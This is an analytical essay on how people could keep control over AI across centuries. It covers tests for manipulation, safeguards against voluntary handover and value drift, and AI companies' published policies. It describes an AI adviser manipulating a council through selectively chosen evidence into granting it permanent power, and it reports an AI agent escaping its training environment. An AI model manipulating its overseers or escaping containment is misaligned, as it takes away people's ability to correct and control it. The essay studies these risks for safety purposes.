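In a hypothetical case, a council votes unanimously to give final authority to the AI adviser it has had for a century. Its members all grew up with the adviser and are certain they are right. Their decision may be wise if good evidence convinced them, but if the adviser manipulated them, human control has ended through a fault in their judgement that they cannot see.

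Either history could lead to this vote. Suppose the council vetoed 400 of the adviser's proposals over the century, then voted to give up its powers because of the harm those vetoes did. An informed council has the full list, has checked a random sample for itself, and knows that 320 of the vetoes did harm. A steered council has read about the effects of only 100 vetoes, 90 of which did harm, and doesn't know that 200 of the 400 did good. Members of both councils are equally sincere and could defend their vote equally well.

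How the council reached its decision matters even to someone who cares only about whether the adviser goes on to govern well. The main reason to expect that it will is the council's judgement, and the steered council based that judgement on a misleading sample.

### What makes influence manipulative

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In rational persuasion, by contrast, honest, rational arguments lead people to beliefs they authentically endorse. The steered council's case looks like manipulation, but other cases are harder to classify. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent prompts someone to stand up. The prompt may be helpful if her vital signs suggest a health risk, and exploitative if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's requirements,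 but she sees the same prompt either way. The paper concludes that current frameworks cannot reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. Nagging is manipulative but hardly hidden, peer pressure need not trick anyone, and misdirection puts no pressure on its victim. One of the entry's examples of manipulation, making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on your advice, is close to the council's situation. But an adviser with a better record than the council's could have the same effect just by reporting that record accurately.

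Definitions of manipulation that require intent may also miss some cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. But an adviser trained on approval might have favoured stories of harmful vetoes only because earlier councils rated those briefings highly. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. The council could set blame aside and ask whether the process that changed its mind was a good guide to what it should think. Five tests might help it decide.

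### Whether the earlier self would approve

One way to check a change of mind is to imagine describing it to the person as she was before. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It also suggested measuring how far such an idealised wish is from a person's present one. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the wish for box B is a short distance away, since Fred would readily agree once he knew. He would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance wish, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

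Yudkowsky thinks people acting on a friend's behalf should stay close to what the friend says he wants. If the friend has heard their argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision.

Both councils' votes would probably fail by that standard. The founders set up the council to keep people in charge, and even after seeing the full list of vetoes, they might have said that people should learn to use the veto better.

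The test would also block much real learning. Most slave traders of 1750 would have rejected the views of their abolitionist grandchildren. Some things can also be learned only by living through them. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have known beforehand and also changes what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a child. A childless person is in a poor position to judge the parent she would become. The founders may likewise have been in a poor position to judge their successors, because they had never lived with a wise adviser for decades.

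Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises the further objection that giving present attitudes the final word makes them infallible. Some people would happily fix their beliefs early and never inquire further, and by this test that could not be a mistake.

A commenter on the essay suggests moving in small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. That would allow learning, but a century of weekly briefings is about 5,200 steps, and a council could approve every one even if the result would have appalled its founders. It also isn't clear who the council's earlier self is, since the founders are dead and the nine members were already used to the adviser when they took their seats.

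### Whether the later self approves

Paul imagines Dracula offering someone the chance to become a vampire. The vampires this person consults all love their new lives and urge her to join them, but their testimony may be worth little, because the bite may have changed what they want. Parents' testimony about having children is more trustworthy, but it raises the same problem. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had, a preference they formed only after the child existed.

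As evidence, the council's nine votes have the same weakness, since whatever changed the members' minds also made them approve of the change. Carlsmith points out that anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person regard the process as "seeing the light".

People may also approve of an outcome because they have no alternative. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available without the person noticing. He argues that if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not show which policy to choose. The council's members might similarly have decided that governing was never worth much because they could no longer understand the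 adviser's proposals.

Adapting what one wants to one's circumstances is not always a mistake. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. Elster himself contrasts the fox with people who know that their options are limited and deliberately cultivate wants they can satisfy. A council member would be doing this if she recognised that people could no longer govern well and chose to put her energy into something else.

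Even approval on reflection may not be enough to show that a change of mind is sound. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. She approves of her obedience, but that approval may itself come from an upbringing that left her few alternatives.

Disapproval would be more informative than approval. Suppose former members who had voted for smaller grants of power spent ten years away from the adviser and came to regret those votes. Their regret would suggest that something had gone wrong, because the adviser had every opportunity to make them content with their decision.

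### Whether the method would survive disclosure

Colburn thinks the fox's preference is a problem because its real explanation has to stay hidden from the fox. Once he realises that he dislikes the grapes only because he can't reach them, he can't keep believing that he dislikes their taste. Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain someone's view only while she is unaware of it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, advertisers link a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure. The link may sell cosmetics, but an advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy that brand would sound silly.

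This test separates the two councils. Of the vetoes in the steered council's briefings, 90% did harm, compared with 37% of the other 300 vetoes. If the members learned this, they would see that their impression came from how the vetoes were selected, and the argument would lose most of its force. The informed council already knows where its evidence came from, so the same kind of disclosure would tell it nothing new.

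The adviser might reply that any briefing has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar excuse with the example of a man on a packed subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

Open methods can still be manipulative. An adviser that raised the same proposal every week for forty years would be hiding nothing, but the council might give in from exhaustion. Members might also accept a method because it had already taught them to distrust their own judgement. If they heard about the adviser's selective briefings, they might conclude that it must have had a good reason. An adviser trained on approval might be unable to report how it chose its examples, and could say without lying that it had picked the most relevant ones.

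### Whether the argument would have failed if it were false

The informed council's argument depends on the facts, since the full list would have refuted it if most vetoes had done good. The steered council's argument succeeded even though half of the vetoes did good. This contrast fits the philosopher Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

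How convinced the members feel matters much less. Suppose they start by putting the chance that a handover would be better than keeping control at 50%, and the adviser could persuade them 99% of the time if a handover would be better. If the adviser could also persuade them 90% of the time when a handover would be worse, their agreement raises the chance that a handover is better only to about 52%. If the adviser could persuade them in just 5% of those cases, their agreement raises the chance to about 95%.

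A very capable adviser might persuade people of falsehoods without meaning to deceive them. Image-recognition systems can fail badly on pictures unlike those in their training data, including pictures altered slightly to fool them. Human judgement may have similar weak spots, since it developed in a world without superintelligent advisers. An AI that sincerely looked for the most convincing moral arguments could find ones that convince people only because of those weak spots.

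Training an AI to defend people against manipulative arguments would probably be harder than training one to produce them. A developer can easily measure whether someone has adopted a view, but the defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful information.

Carlsmith considers a simpler check, which is whether a speaker could have convinced someone of anything, whatever the message. If so, that counts against the speaker's influence. But the check would also count against the attachment people form to whichever town they grow up in, which few would call brainwashing. It could also miss a message that distorts people's judgement because of its content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might think the novel brainwashes people, then read it and consider it a revelation.

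Nobody can check whether the novel would still persuade people if egoism were wrong, because a scientist can't vary whether egoism is wrong the way they can vary a dose. Philosophers who believe in basic moral truths also usually think those truths could not have been different.

The council's decision has the same difficulty. Whether vetoes cause deaths is a factual question, so the members can ask whether the argument would have changed if the facts had been different. This test doesn't cover the moral question of whether people should govern themselves even if more people die as a result, so the informed council's argument passes only on its factual part.

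### Whether people reach the same view independently

If people with different upbringings and different advisers all came to favour a handover, one adviser's methods could not explain it. Yudkowsky looks for this kind of agreement, and would have the AI leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices people have not yet made. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal, limits the AI to acting where idealised versions of most existing people would predictably want the same things.

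A vote of nine to nil looks like strong agreement. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. If all nine judge independently, a unanimous vote for a handover is far more likely when a handover is right than when it is wrong:

(0.7/0.3)⁹ ≈ 2,050 times more likely

If all nine members follow one adviser that has a 70% chance of being right, their unanimous vote is only about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as likely when the conclusion is right as when it is wrong. Nine independent members, each with the same 70% chance of being right, would provide equally strong evidence by splitting five to four.

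Separate advisers with similar training would not be independent, and people also share the weak spots of human judgement. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of himself as he learns more, however he tries to avoid it, but is still in some sense wrong. Shared circumstances could mislead people too. If AI left human officials in every country with nothing useful to do, people everywhere might decide that governing wasn't worth the trouble because they could no longer usefully do it.

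Disagreement is also hard to interpret. The values someone reaches after long reflection may depend on which books they read first or whom they happened to meet. Two councils could therefore reason carefully from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions without either having been manipulated.

### How much depends on whether there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some also believe that moral facts are what *The despair of normative realism bot* calls "over and above" facts about the natural world. Carlsmith distinguishes three possibilities in a reply to a comment on his essay, and how much the tests matter depends on which is true.

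Suppose there are moral truths and ideal reflection always leads to them. Then if people who have reflected well independently reach the same view, their agreement is strong evidence that the view is true. The founders' disapproval matters little if they had thought about the question less, just as a mathematician's early doubts about a theorem matter little once she understands the proof.

Even ideal reflection, though, may miss some moral truths. Everyone might then reason as well as possible and still agree on something false. Reflection would remain the best method people have, but none of the tests could reveal an error common to all good reasoning.

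Or perhaps the only things valuable for a person are those she would value after ideal reflection. Carlsmith finds no neutral way to decide which kind of reflection counts as ideal. The facts don't settle, for example, whether it should include reading the novel about egoism. He concludes that people have to choose which of their possible selves to trust, and that they partly create their own values by choosing. An altruist who refused to read the novel would not necessarily be making a mistake, and the same is true of a council that refused to become one that wanted a handover. Hidden influence would then be especially serious, because it would take the choice away from the people whose values were at stake.

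Nobody knows which of these possibilities is correct. Under such uncertainty, Yudkowsky advises being slow to act when people's idealised future selves would say "yes", and listening carefully when they would say "no". For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

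By that standard, an argument the council could neither follow nor test might justify caution, but not permanently giving up its powers. Waiting prolongs any harm that human rule causes, but that doesn't show that the adviser's argument is sound.

### What the council could have recorded

Anyone judging the nine-to-nil vote would need facts from long before it, and many of those would be available only if earlier councils had recorded them.

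| Test | What would settle it | Could people record it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would approve | What the founders, and each member on joining, would have thought of the final argument | Partly. They could write down what would change their minds, but not answer arguments they had never heard |
| The later self approves | Whether the members still approved after years away from the adviser | Yes for earlier and smaller grants of power, but not for the final vote before it took effect |
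| The method would survive disclosure | How the adviser chose what to show the council, and whether members would have objected | Mostly. They could keep every briefing and everything it left out, but would need to understand the adviser's internal workings to know why it chose as it did |
| The argument would have failed if it were false | How often the adviser could persuade similar people of false claims | Yes for factual claims, through trials on questions with known answers, but not for basic moral claims |
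| People reach the same view independently | What similar people with other advisers, or none, came to believe | Only if such people existed throughout the century |

A historian with a complete archive could discover the steered council's mistake even after a hundred years, by counting the harmful vetoes inside and outside the briefings and finding the gap between 90% and 37%. This would work only if people, or another AI, had judged which vetoes did harm. If the adviser had made those judgements too, the archive might contain the adviser's errors.

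The comparison with other people is the hardest one to make late. A council that first thought of it in the hundredth year could not go back and raise a generation without the adviser. It could consult a country that had used a different adviser, if there was one, but after a century of trade, argument and shared schoolbooks, the two countries' views would not be fully independent.

With good records, the informed council could show that nobody had misled it about its vetoes. It would have much more trouble showing that its members were right to care so little about governing, or that they would have cared as little if they had grown up with another adviser.

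## Safeguards against the three exits and what they cost

Good records could help a historian judge the council's vote, but by then the adviser would already be governing, so safeguards have to be in place before the vote. Most safeguards make one exit less likely without addressing the others, and nearly all would also obstruct some changes that people would be right to make.

### Making a handover harder

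The most direct safeguard against voluntary handover is an AI that refuses permanent authority, or accepts authority only on terms that let people take it back. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have and will cooperate with people who oversee or revoke the power it does have. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers granting them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step, and wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

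Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but it should not resist oversight through lies or sabotage. Anthropic ties this priority to the current period of AI development, so it leaves open what Claude's successors should do later.

An adviser that declined permanent power would be disobeying the council on one of the largest questions about the council's future. The council would lose fairly little, since it could still give the adviser almost any job as long as it could later dismiss the adviser. A bigger problem is that the council may never offer irrevocable power all at once. It may instead delegate thousands of small tasks, and the adviser would have to notice when one more, harmless in itself, would leave people unable to manage without it. The council could also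 replace a reluctant adviser with a willing one, so refusal protects human control only if willing AIs are hard to find or train.

Another safeguard is to make every grant of power to an AI expire. In 1689 the English Parliament let the Crown discipline a standing army, but only under an act that lapsed within the year. British armed forces law still lapses unless Parliament renews it. An AI's power would likewise end if people did nothing, assuming the AI stepped down on time.

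Renewal can become a habit, though. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Even so, an expiry date that rarely has any effect could matter a lot over long periods. If a ten-year grant has a 5% chance of lapsing each time it comes up for renewal, it lasts 200 years on average, so control returns to people at a rate of 0.5% a year. If the chance of a new grant is 0.1% a year, people would govern about 83% of the time in the long run, compared with 9% at the earlier return rate of 0.01%.

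A trial period would let the adviser run one province for ten years while people ran the others. This would show whether it governed competently, but like any record of good behaviour, it would reveal much less about its motives. If the province dismissed its officials at the start, nobody could take over from the adviser at the end. The province could keep them on to shadow the adviser, but it would then pay for two administrations, and officials whose decisions never took effect might soon stop taking those decisions seriously.

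A compulsory delay between the vote and the transfer of power would work best against short-lived enthusiasm. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect faded within ten months, so a five-year wait should remove much of the effect of a single persuasive argument. The delay would do little if the adviser kept briefing the council during the wait, and a generation whose values had drifted would probably feel the same after five years.

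Constitutions often require a supermajority for large changes, but giving an AI authority should take more votes than taking it back. If both require two thirds, a minority of just over a third can keep the AI in power. A constitution could instead require two thirds to grant authority and a simple majority to recall it. Governments might then hand over and take back authority more often than is convenient, which would make it hard for the AI to plan long term.

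### What a second vote adds

The council could also require a separate body to confirm any handover. If h is the yearly chance that the council votes for one, and q is the chance that the second body then agrees, the yearly chance of a handover falls to

h × q

With h at 0.1% and a second body that agrees one time in ten, the yearly chance is 0.01%, a tenfold reduction.

But q is the chance that the second body agrees once the council has already agreed. A body that would reject nine out of ten proposals on its own might accept most of those that had convinced the council, because the same adviser had convinced both. Let c be the chance that whatever swayed the council also sways the second body, and suppose that otherwise the second body agrees one time in ten. Then

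q = c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

The table shows how long human control would last if only a council vote for a handover could end it and the chance of such a vote were 0.1% each year.

| Chance that the same influence sways both bodies | Chance of confirmation | Control lasts 1,000 years | Control lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 83% | 15% |
| 50% | 55% | 58% | 0.4% |
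| 90% | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| No second vote | – | 37% | 0.005% |

A second body that nearly always follows the same adviser is hardly better than none. Adding a third and a fourth doesn't help enough, because the chance of confirmation can never fall below c. Making one body independent would be more useful.

The council must also be limited in how often it can ask. If it could resubmit the same proposal every year, even an independent body with a one-in-ten chance of agreeing each time, regardless of past refusals, would more likely than not agree within seven years. A rule that allowed one attempt per generation would prevent this, but it would also delay a later council with a much better case.

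How much people lose by requiring a second vote depends on how well the second body judges. They lose little if it confirms nine in ten wise handovers and only one in ten foolish ones. But if it simply dislikes change and rejects nine in ten handovers, wise or foolish, they lose most of the wise ones.

The second vote also does nothing about exits that happen without a vote, such as a council that stops meeting, because the second body has no decision to confirm. At the earlier rates of 0.05% a year for handover, 0.03% for persuasion and 0.02% for drift, a fully independent second body would raise the chance of control lasting 1,000 years from 37% to 76% if persuasion always ended in a vote, as a handover does. If persuaded councils instead stopped using their powers without a vote, the chance would rise only to 58%.

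### Keeping the adviser from winning the argument

The council could forbid its adviser to argue for giving AI more authority, but the adviser's factual answers might still persuade members. If a member asks how many people died because of last year's vetoes, an honest answer may be the strongest argument for a handover she hears. A rule against giving such answers would make the council govern worse.

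Regulating the evidence an adviser presents might be better than regulating the adviser's conclusions. Whenever a briefing concerned AI's authority, the adviser would have to supply every relevant case, or a random sample that someone else had drawn. This would have prevented the misleading summary of five harmful vetoes. It would not help with questions that have no cases to count, such as whether self-government matters for its own sake.

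OpenAI already has some rules on influence in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) stated that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. It also promised not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the revision of 29 October 2026 and found those commitments unchanged.

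The revision also made human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model may point out a consequence that a user has overlooked, such as how they might feel tomorrow about an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly warns about a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". This conflicts directly with Bentham's Bulldog's proposal that an AI could rule based on what people would want after ideal reflection.

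In another new section, OpenAI asks models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any sign that oversight has failed. OpenAI wants its models to use more judgement as they become more capable. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says they need to handle situations their instructions don't cover while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

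These commitments are more specific than most, but OpenAI writes the Spec and can change it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases.

A very difficult case would be a council that has all the facts, has reflected for years, and still orders its AI adviser to rule permanently. The adviser would have to choose between doing what people intend and keeping humanity in control. Under the 2025 version, a model should do nothing if two of its most basic rules conflict. If that applied here, people would stay in charge by default.

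### Second opinions and people without AI

Several advisers protect a council better than one if they make different mistakes, and the council can partly test in advance whether they do. If two advisers each get 10% of a set of factual questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 8%, the second adviser catches only one in five of the first one's mistakes and adds little protection for its cost. Independent errors on factual questions would not show that the advisers' judgments about who should govern are also independent.

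Advisers could also differ in how long they have known the council. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that if an AI system needs a long memory for its work, other systems with less context could supervise it and retest it often. They wouldn't understand every decision, but they could stop a disastrous one. A council could bring in a new adviser every few years who hasn't seen the old one's briefings. Each newcomer would miss a lot and might raise the same foolish objections.

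Competition between the advisers might also lead them to flatter the council, if it could choose which one to consult and each depended on its approval for work. All five would then tell a proud council that its vetoes were wise.

The surest way to get an independent judgement is to ask people who have not used the adviser. A jury of a few hundred citizens could spend six months away from AI, hear human witnesses on both sides and then vote on whether to confirm a handover. The jurors would know less than the council and might reject a good proposal because they couldn't follow the evidence. Their witnesses would also have learned much of what they know from AI. A jury would therefore be a poor way to set a budget, but it could work well as a second body that votes, after the council, on decisions nobody can reverse.

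Such a jury needs people who can still weigh evidence without help, and a society could lose them within a few generations. Ancient Athens chose the 500 members of its governing council by lot each year and let no citizen serve more than twice, so a large share of citizens had some experience of running the city. A modern country could require everyone to spend a year in local government. Many would resent it, and local services such as road repair might get worse. But people would keep the habit of deciding things together, though they could still conclude that an AI should do the job.

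### Noticing drift

Compulsory service would slow one cause of drift, the loss of practice, but values could still shift in other ways. People need a fixed baseline to notice such shifts, so the founders could record what they valued and why, and later governments could ask the public the same questions every ten years. A survey of 50,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a steady shift of 0.1 points a year would show by the next survey. A poll of 2,000 people could miss it for two decades or more.

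But the survey could fail to detect value drift if the words in its questions change meaning. People two centuries from now might still agree that "citizens should govern themselves" but mean only that citizens should be able to choose their AI's tone of voice.

Finnveden and colleagues list warning signs for an institution run by AI systems, including that a system endorses something that less informed versions of itself strongly reject, that systems with different experiences can't resolve a disagreement, and that a system begins to doubt the institution's founding principles. People could watch for the same signs in themselves, but the movement against slavery would have shown all three. When an AI shows such a sign, its designers can study the cause and modify the system, but a government that modified its citizens in the same way would be brainwashing them.

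A regular review would at least make people decide what to do about any drift they found. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could make its own. New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to call a convention to revise the state's constitution, and they voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. A review of human control could easily have the same result, with voters who had grown up with the adviser approving whatever they were used to. A review works much better if somebody outside the arrangement takes part.

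Protected communities could provide those outsiders. Some towns might live without AI advice, or with AI systems that different developers had trained on different material, and the rest of the country would promise to leave them alone. If people in these towns still wanted to govern themselves after a century and people elsewhere did not, the AI advising everyone else would be a plausible cause. The towns could also supply jurors, teachers and, if necessary, a government.

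The Amish show that a community can refuse much of modern technology for generations and still grow, but they depend on the surrounding country to defend them. People who join or leave such communities also differ from those who don't, which makes comparisons with the rest of the population less reliable. Children in an AI-free town, who never agreed to the experiment, might miss treatments that would have saved their lives. The towns would protect human control only if the majority had to listen to them, and giving them a veto over a handover would let perhaps 1% of the population overrule everyone else.

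### Lasting control and openness to revision

None of these measures stops people from changing their minds. To close the drift exit completely, a government would have to ensure that no generation ever stopped wanting to rule itself. It would have to control what schools taught, what people read and probably what they said to one another. It would also have to stop people from correcting mistakes in the values it was protecting. If it left people free to think and argue, they might eventually decide that AI should rule, or lose interest in the question.

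Finnveden and colleagues warn that very stable institutions could be an existential risk if their values were poorly chosen and inflexible, but that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. An institution could prevent value drift by halting progress in philosophy, though they hope few would.

Some have been willing to accept that trade-off. In Plato's *Laws*, the main speaker praises the Egyptians for fixing their styles of painting and music and forbidding any change for ten thousand years. He wants his own city to control its poets in the same spirit. But he would also send a few older citizens abroad to study foreign customs and report to a council that could improve the laws.

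Mill's *On Liberty* suggests that censorship could also defeat its own purpose. Mill argued that people who never hear their opinions challenged come to hold them as dead dogma and can't defend them. A population that had never heard a good argument for AI rule might therefore be persuaded by the first one that got past the censors.

The choice also depends on how much is wrong with present values. Let e be the chance that they contain a grave error that open debate would correct, and E the harm of never correcting it. Let d be the chance that drift would end human control, and D the harm if it did. Freezing values is better only if

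d × D > e × E

Almost every past society made grave moral errors, so e could be high. If e is 90% and d is 50%, freezing is worthwhile only if losing human control would be at least 1.8 times as bad as making today's errors permanent. Someone who thinks open debate rarely corrects such errors would use a lower e and find freezing more attractive.

Others would leave the future open and accept that human control may end. Bentham's Bulldog goes furthest and would let reflective AIs lead the revision of moral views. Carlsmith doesn't argue for AI rule, but he is wary of trying to control the future too tightly, and keeping humans in control permanently would require very tight control.

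One compromise is to entrench a single rule, that people can give AI any authority as long as they can take it back, and leave everything else to each generation. This would restrict nobody's speech and would let values change. It resembles the way Germany's constitution protects democracy from amendment. Someone who believes that human rule is itself the great moral error, because of how people treat animals or might treat digital minds, would object that the rule entrenches that error. The rule would also do nothing about a population that kept the power to govern but didn't want to use it.

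### Limiting how far AI gets ahead of people

People might face an easier choice if their advisers were only somewhat cleverer than them. People could then follow the advisers' arguments, check more of their work, and take over again if necessary. OpenAI proposed a limit of this kind on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They write that keeping people in control is both a reason to build AI and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

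Most proposals to restrain AI assume that it might be hostile or that someone might misuse it. But the post quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI". That is close to the situation of a council with an obedient adviser whose reasoning it can't follow.

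OpenAI says AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. It also says a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

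OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limits based on perplexity and other measurements. He expected further transformative abilities once the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, but he didn't propose that range as the limit.

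Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The measure has problems too. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a response to Pachocki's version, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that companies cut text into pieces, called tokens, of different sizes. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log score of 1,000. If one company cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the models' averages per token are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI,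 so comparing the averages directly would count against Anthropic.

Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, since anyone can divide by words instead of tokens. Their answer to the wider complaint, that this was not a specific proposal, is fair for a first statement, but by giving it they also concede that there is not yet a limit for anyone to obey.

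In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised three objections that don't depend on the arithmetic. A company could make a model's perplexity worse without making it much less useful. The limit would cover the first stage of training but might leave out later stages, which add many abilities. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while they waited, so a company that abandoned the limit could suddenly jump ahead. He would prefer caps on computing power or mandatory delays before companies use new models. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but he agrees that limiting early training alone is not enough and would stop all training until companies had agreed on rules.

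A more basic weakness for human control over centuries is that perplexity measures only the AI. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, so people can't use the score to judge how far ahead the models are at persuading a council or running a country. A limit that loosens whenever people feel more confident in their safeguards may also slow AI down without ever stopping it at a particular level. The delay could still be valuable, because it would give people time to build second bodies, independent advisers and the other safeguards.

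The post leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. One way to keep the gap small would be to improve people's own abilities. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk supports connecting human brains to computers so that people keep an advantage. This would raise the drift problem in a new form, since people who thought partly with a machine might soon want different things.

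### Competition between companies and states

Limits on AI depend on agreement to keep them. In a post, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. It says this came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Yet the same post also praises competition, which OpenAI says gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power.

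Anthropic's chief executive faces a similar bind. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of a commercial race to the bottom and called for slower progress, but also argued that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. He announced some steps on the day of OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a race, though very short for anyone thinking about centuries. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps, and argues that the size of the risks depends on what developers and societies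 choose to do.

Competition can weaken every safeguard against an exit. If one company's AI declines permanent power, a rival can sell one that accepts it. A country that requires a five-year wait and two votes before giving an AI command of its missiles may fear a neighbour that has already handed over command of its own. It might then use an emergency clause to bypass its rules without repealing them.

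Governments could resist this pressure more easily if they could see what their rivals were doing. According to Mowshowitz, the safety organisation Apollo Research has called for companies to report to government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would not stop a race, but without them no company or state can know whether the others are holding back, and each has an excuse to assume they are not.

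Competition also changes how much protection many independent societies provide. Suppose twenty states each have a 0.1% chance a year of handing final authority to AI. If the others would keep governing themselves after one did so, the chance that human control ends everywhere is tiny, and the states can learn from one another. If the first handover would force all the others to follow, the yearly chance is about 2%, and human control has only a 14% chance of lasting a century. A single world council of twelve people would remove the competition, but all of humanity would then rely on their judgement, and probably on the advice of one AI.
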